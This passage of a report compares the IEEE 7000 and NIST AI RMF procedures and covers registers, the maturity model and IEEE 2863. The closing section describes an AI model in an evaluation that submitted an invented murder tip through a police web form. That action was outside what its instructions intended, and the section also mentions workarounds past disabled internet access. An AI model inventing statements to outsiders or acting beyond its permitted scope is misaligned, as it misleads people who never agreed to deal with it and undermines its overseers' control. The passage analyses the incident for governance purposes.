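Incidents are a second gap. Updating the Value Register after launch can show that a requirement has failed, but somebody also has to be ready to switch the system off at any hour and tell the people it harmed (MANAGE 2.4 and 4.3). Few companies seem ready for this. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites 2022 figures for large companies, of which 76 per cent reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy on the subject, but only 2 per cent reported keeping an incident log.

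The third gap is retirement. If TM had launched and later closed, its patients would still have needed their records, and the doctors who rated colleagues would have wanted to know what happened to the ratings. An IEEE 7000 team would plan for this only if a participant raised it, whereas GOVERN 1.7 covers phasing systems out safely.

### A combined order of work

An organisation that uses both should run them as one project with one set of files. The order below follows from the crosswalk.

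| Step | Who does it | Sources | Record that serves both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the system and name who can stop it | An executive | GOVERN 1.6 and 2.3 | Inventory entry |
| 2. Describe the system, its setting and its suppliers | Product manager and engineers | IEEE 7000 clause 7; MAP 1 to 4 | Concept of operations |
| 3. Find and rank the values | Value Lead, stakeholders and top management | Clause 8; MAP 5; GOVERN 5 | Stakeholder list and signed ranking |
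| 4. Write requirements, thresholds and risk tolerances | Value Lead, engineers and management | Clause 9; MAP 1.5 and 1.6 | Value Register |
| 5. Look for threats and choose controls | Engineers and Risk Lead | Clause 10; MANAGE 1 | Value Register, with likelihoods |
| 6. Test against the thresholds | People who did not build the system | MEASURE 1 and 2 | Dated test plan and results |
| 7. Decide whether to launch | The executive from step 1 | MANAGE 1.1 and 1.4 | Signed list of residual risks |
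| 8. Monitor, handle incidents and retire the system | Operations staff | Clause 11; MEASURE 3; MANAGE 2.4 and 4; GOVERN 1.7 | Incident log, linked to the register |

Step 4 has to come after step 3, because a risk office that sets tolerances before step 3 will set them only for the harms it already knows. It also has to come before step 6, because a team that sets tolerances after the test can choose numbers that the product passes.

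The Value Register can hold most of the records for both frameworks if the team adds one column for the risk tolerance and another for the AI RMF subcategory. An auditor can then sort the register by value or by NIST outcome. The inventory and the incident log should stay separate because they cover every system in the company.

The two procedures will sometimes lead to different priorities. Suppose the specialist website's managers rank honesty first among their values. One threat to honesty is that the site's ranking gradually comes to favour doctors who pay higher fees. The risk team puts the chance at 2 per cent a year and expects moderate damage, so the threat is near the bottom of the company's risk list. The company could document and accept this risk under the AI RMF, but IEEE 7000 calls for a control because the threat is realistic and affects the company's most important value.

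A workable rule is to use the value ranking to decide which values get a requirement and at least one control, and the risk estimate to decide how much more to spend. In this case, the engineers could keep all fee data out of the ranking model, which might take a day. If the only effective control cost half the company's income, management would have to choose whether to adopt it. If management declined, the register should record that it accepted a risk to the value it had ranked first.

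The reverse conflict is more dangerous. A company may rank speed last while its own tests show that many urgent patients will wait three weeks too long. NIST gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death, and the company should do the same wherever it ranks speed.

Insurance causes a smaller disagreement. The AI RMF counts transferring a risk as a legitimate response, and a policy that pays out after a scandal may cover the company's losses. But the website would still have deceived patients, so the entry should remain open in the Value Register.

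### The IEEE-USA maturity model

NIST left implementation tiers out of the AI RMF, so an organisation that follows it has no official way to measure its progress. IEEE-USA partly filled this gap in July 2024 by publishing the 30-page *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024), which contains a questionnaire based on the AI RMF and guidelines for scoring the answers. The details below come from *Evolving AI Risk Management*, in which five of that publication's six contributors described the model in January 2024.

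The questionnaire groups its statements under nine topics and three stages of a system's life. Three topics apply from planning onwards, four more from data collection and model building, and the last two from deployment. Each statement describes something specific that a company does and can prove, such as "We document the business value of this AI system", rather than a general claim like "our AI is fair". Dotan and colleagues count 60 statements, although their appendix lists 59. Evaluators can score the company as a whole or each system separately, and can save time by scoring only the nine topics instead of every statement.

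The evaluator rates each statement or topic low, medium or high on three metrics:

- Coverage is how many of the relevant NIST activities the company carries out.
- Robustness is how well it carries them out: whether the work is regular, systematic and properly funded, whether trained people do it, whether it adapts to change, and whether it involves senior management and all the main departments. Dotan and colleagues took these ideals from the tiers in NIST's privacy and cybersecurity frameworks.
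- Input diversity is how wide a range of people, inside and outside the company, contributes.

Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points give 2; 6 or 7 give 3; 8 give 4; and 9 give 5. The evaluator also has to write down the evidence for each score.

Dotan and colleagues tried this for the topic "Measuring risk" on two companies' public documents. One was a 1,200-word safety statement that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published in April 2023. The other was an 18-page set of standards for the English test run by Duolingo, a language-learning company.

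| Metric | OpenAI's statement | Duolingo's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low: of NIST's risk areas, only performance and privacy | High: all but environmental impact and third-party issues |
| Robustness | Low: hardly any detail on how the work is done | Medium: detailed goals and activities, but little proof that staff carry them out |
| Input diversity | Low: one sentence on learning from gradual release | Low: no direct consultation of test takers or universities |
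| Points | 3 | 6 |
| Score | 1 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

The scores apply to the documents and show little about how either company worked, even in 2023. They also depend on which documents the evaluator picks. In December 2023 OpenAI published a 27-page framework on catastrophic risks, which Dotan and colleagues call very detailed. It did not affect the score because their only evidence about OpenAI was the April statement.

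IEEE 7000 would most improve input diversity, the metric on which both companies did badly. If Duolingo had asked test takers and universities what they feared and used the answers, its input diversity could have risen to high. That would have brought it to 8 points and a score of 4 with no other change.

Average scores can point to a particular weakness. A company that scores well on GOVERN but badly on the other three functions may have written policies that nobody carries out. Dotan and colleagues warn that evaluators are likely to differ widely, and that a company can score well and still cause harm because the model rates the process and not the results. The model is therefore reasonable for comparing departments within one company, or this year with last year, if the same people do the scoring, but it is poor for comparing two suppliers.

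The January list also has gaps. Dotan and colleagues say its statements cover every subcategory of the AI RMF, but none cites MEASURE 2.6, on safety, or MAP 1.5, on setting risk tolerances. A company that uses the model should check that its copy has a statement on each and write any that are missing.

### IEEE 2863 on organisational governance

IEEE now has its own text on governing AI across a whole organisation, IEEE 2863, the *Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. It is outside the 7000 series, and IEEE (2026) lists it as active. IEEE authorised the project in February 2020, and the Standards Board approved the text on 4 June 2026. In August the listing still had "Approved Draft" in the title, so IEEE had probably not finished editing the text. A reseller offers the draft for 102 US dollars.

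IEEE 2863 is for the governing body, typically the board, of an organisation that develops or uses AI. It contains principles for the board to consider and prioritise, processes for putting them into practice, and case studies of AI applications.

IEEE 2863 overlaps with GOVERN, so a company already using GOVERN has no urgent need for a second set of governance principles. The case studies may still make 2863 worth buying, because they include examples of resolving conflicts between principles, and NIST gives no procedure for that. A company that uses only IEEE 7000 has more to gain, since 2863 covers governance above the level of a single project. It would be sensible to wait for the edited version before basing company policy on it.

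Another IEEE project, still unfinished in May 2026, covers ethics oversight in organisations of any size, including qualifications for the people who do it and certification for AI developers.

### An agent with no fixed use

Both procedures are hard to apply to an AI agent that can browse the web and operate software for any purpose. IEEE 7000 begins with a context of use and MAP begins with an intended purpose, but "whatever the user asks for" doesn't specify either.

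A team can avoid this problem by listing the agent's possible actions instead of its uses. Reading a public web page affects almost nobody, but sending a message, submitting a form, making a payment or deleting a file affects someone who may never have agreed to deal with an agent. The list is short enough for a Value Lead to ask participants the three ethical questions about each kind of action, and to invite people the actions affect, such as those who run public websites. Under the AI RMF, the team can use the same list to define the system's scope. Much of GOVERN and MANAGE applies as usual, because an inventory, an incident log and an off switch are useful whatever the agent is doing.

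On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had instructed the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

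According to the site's records, the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in the second week of October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the case in one of four categories of unintended behaviour and describes the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal.

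### Analysis: what each procedure would have asked for beforehand

This analysis has the benefit of hindsight, and Anthropic had no duty to follow either procedure.

Under IEEE 7000, the team would have had to name the indirect stakeholders of the test. With random web pages, these are the people who run the pages and anyone who acts on what arrives through them. The question about consequences covers what happens if a system operates on a large scale, which here means that many strangers receive invented messages. In answering the question about duty, the team would probably have brought up honesty. They would then have written a requirement such as "the agent sends no invented statement to anyone outside the test".

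That requirement has an advantage over Anthropic's instructions, which listed forbidden acts and so protected only against what their writers thought of. An engineer who asks what could defeat the requirement will soon think of forms, because a form is the usual way to send text to a website. But this works only if the team treats an automated test as a system worth analysing. IEEE 7000 is for products and services, and few companies would hold a stakeholder workshop for an internal evaluation.

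Several AI RMF outcomes are relevant to this case. Under MAP 3.3, a team defines the system's scope, but "randomly selected" pages have no defined scope. Under MAP 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, and here a team could easily have rated one step instead of the whole run. To use invented figures, suppose one web page in 10,000 has a form through which a false statement could do serious harm, and the agent submits something on a fifth of those pages. The chance of such a submission on any single page is 1 in 50,000, which most people would call negligible. But if the agent visits 50,000 pages, the expected number of such submissions is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

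The AI RMF is more helpful on the delay. GOVERN 4.3 covers practices for testing AI, identifying incidents and sharing information, and MANAGE 4.3 covers telling affected communities about incidents, but neither sets a deadline. The monitoring outcomes are written for systems in production or after deployment, so a company could decide that they don't apply to a test. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which internet access was meant to be off. Anthropic later widened the review to tests that deliberately allowed access.

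So IEEE 7000 would have given the team a better chance of preventing the tip, and the AI RMF a better chance of finding it sooner. A combined register entry could have looked like this constructed one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | Honesty towards people outside the test |
| EVR | The agent sends no invented statement to anyone outside the test |
| Threat | A page has a form, and the instructions do not mention forms |
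| Likelihood | 63 per cent for at least one serious case in a run of 50,000 pages |
| Control | Software outside the model blocks every submission |
| Test before the run | 200 copied pages with forms, including police and emergency services; none gets through |
| Monitoring | A daily search of the logs for submissions |
| If it fails | Stop the run and tell the recipient within one working day |

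Anthropic responded similarly after the event. According to Bot Mutiny, the company built tools that blocked all the cases it had described, and it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

Switching off internet access is a stronger measure than filtering submissions, because an agent that works offline on stored copies of web pages cannot send a tip to anyone. A filter that stops all 200 submissions in a test could still let through as many as 1.5 per cent in general. If the agent tried to submit 10,000 forms in a run, up to 150 could reach someone.
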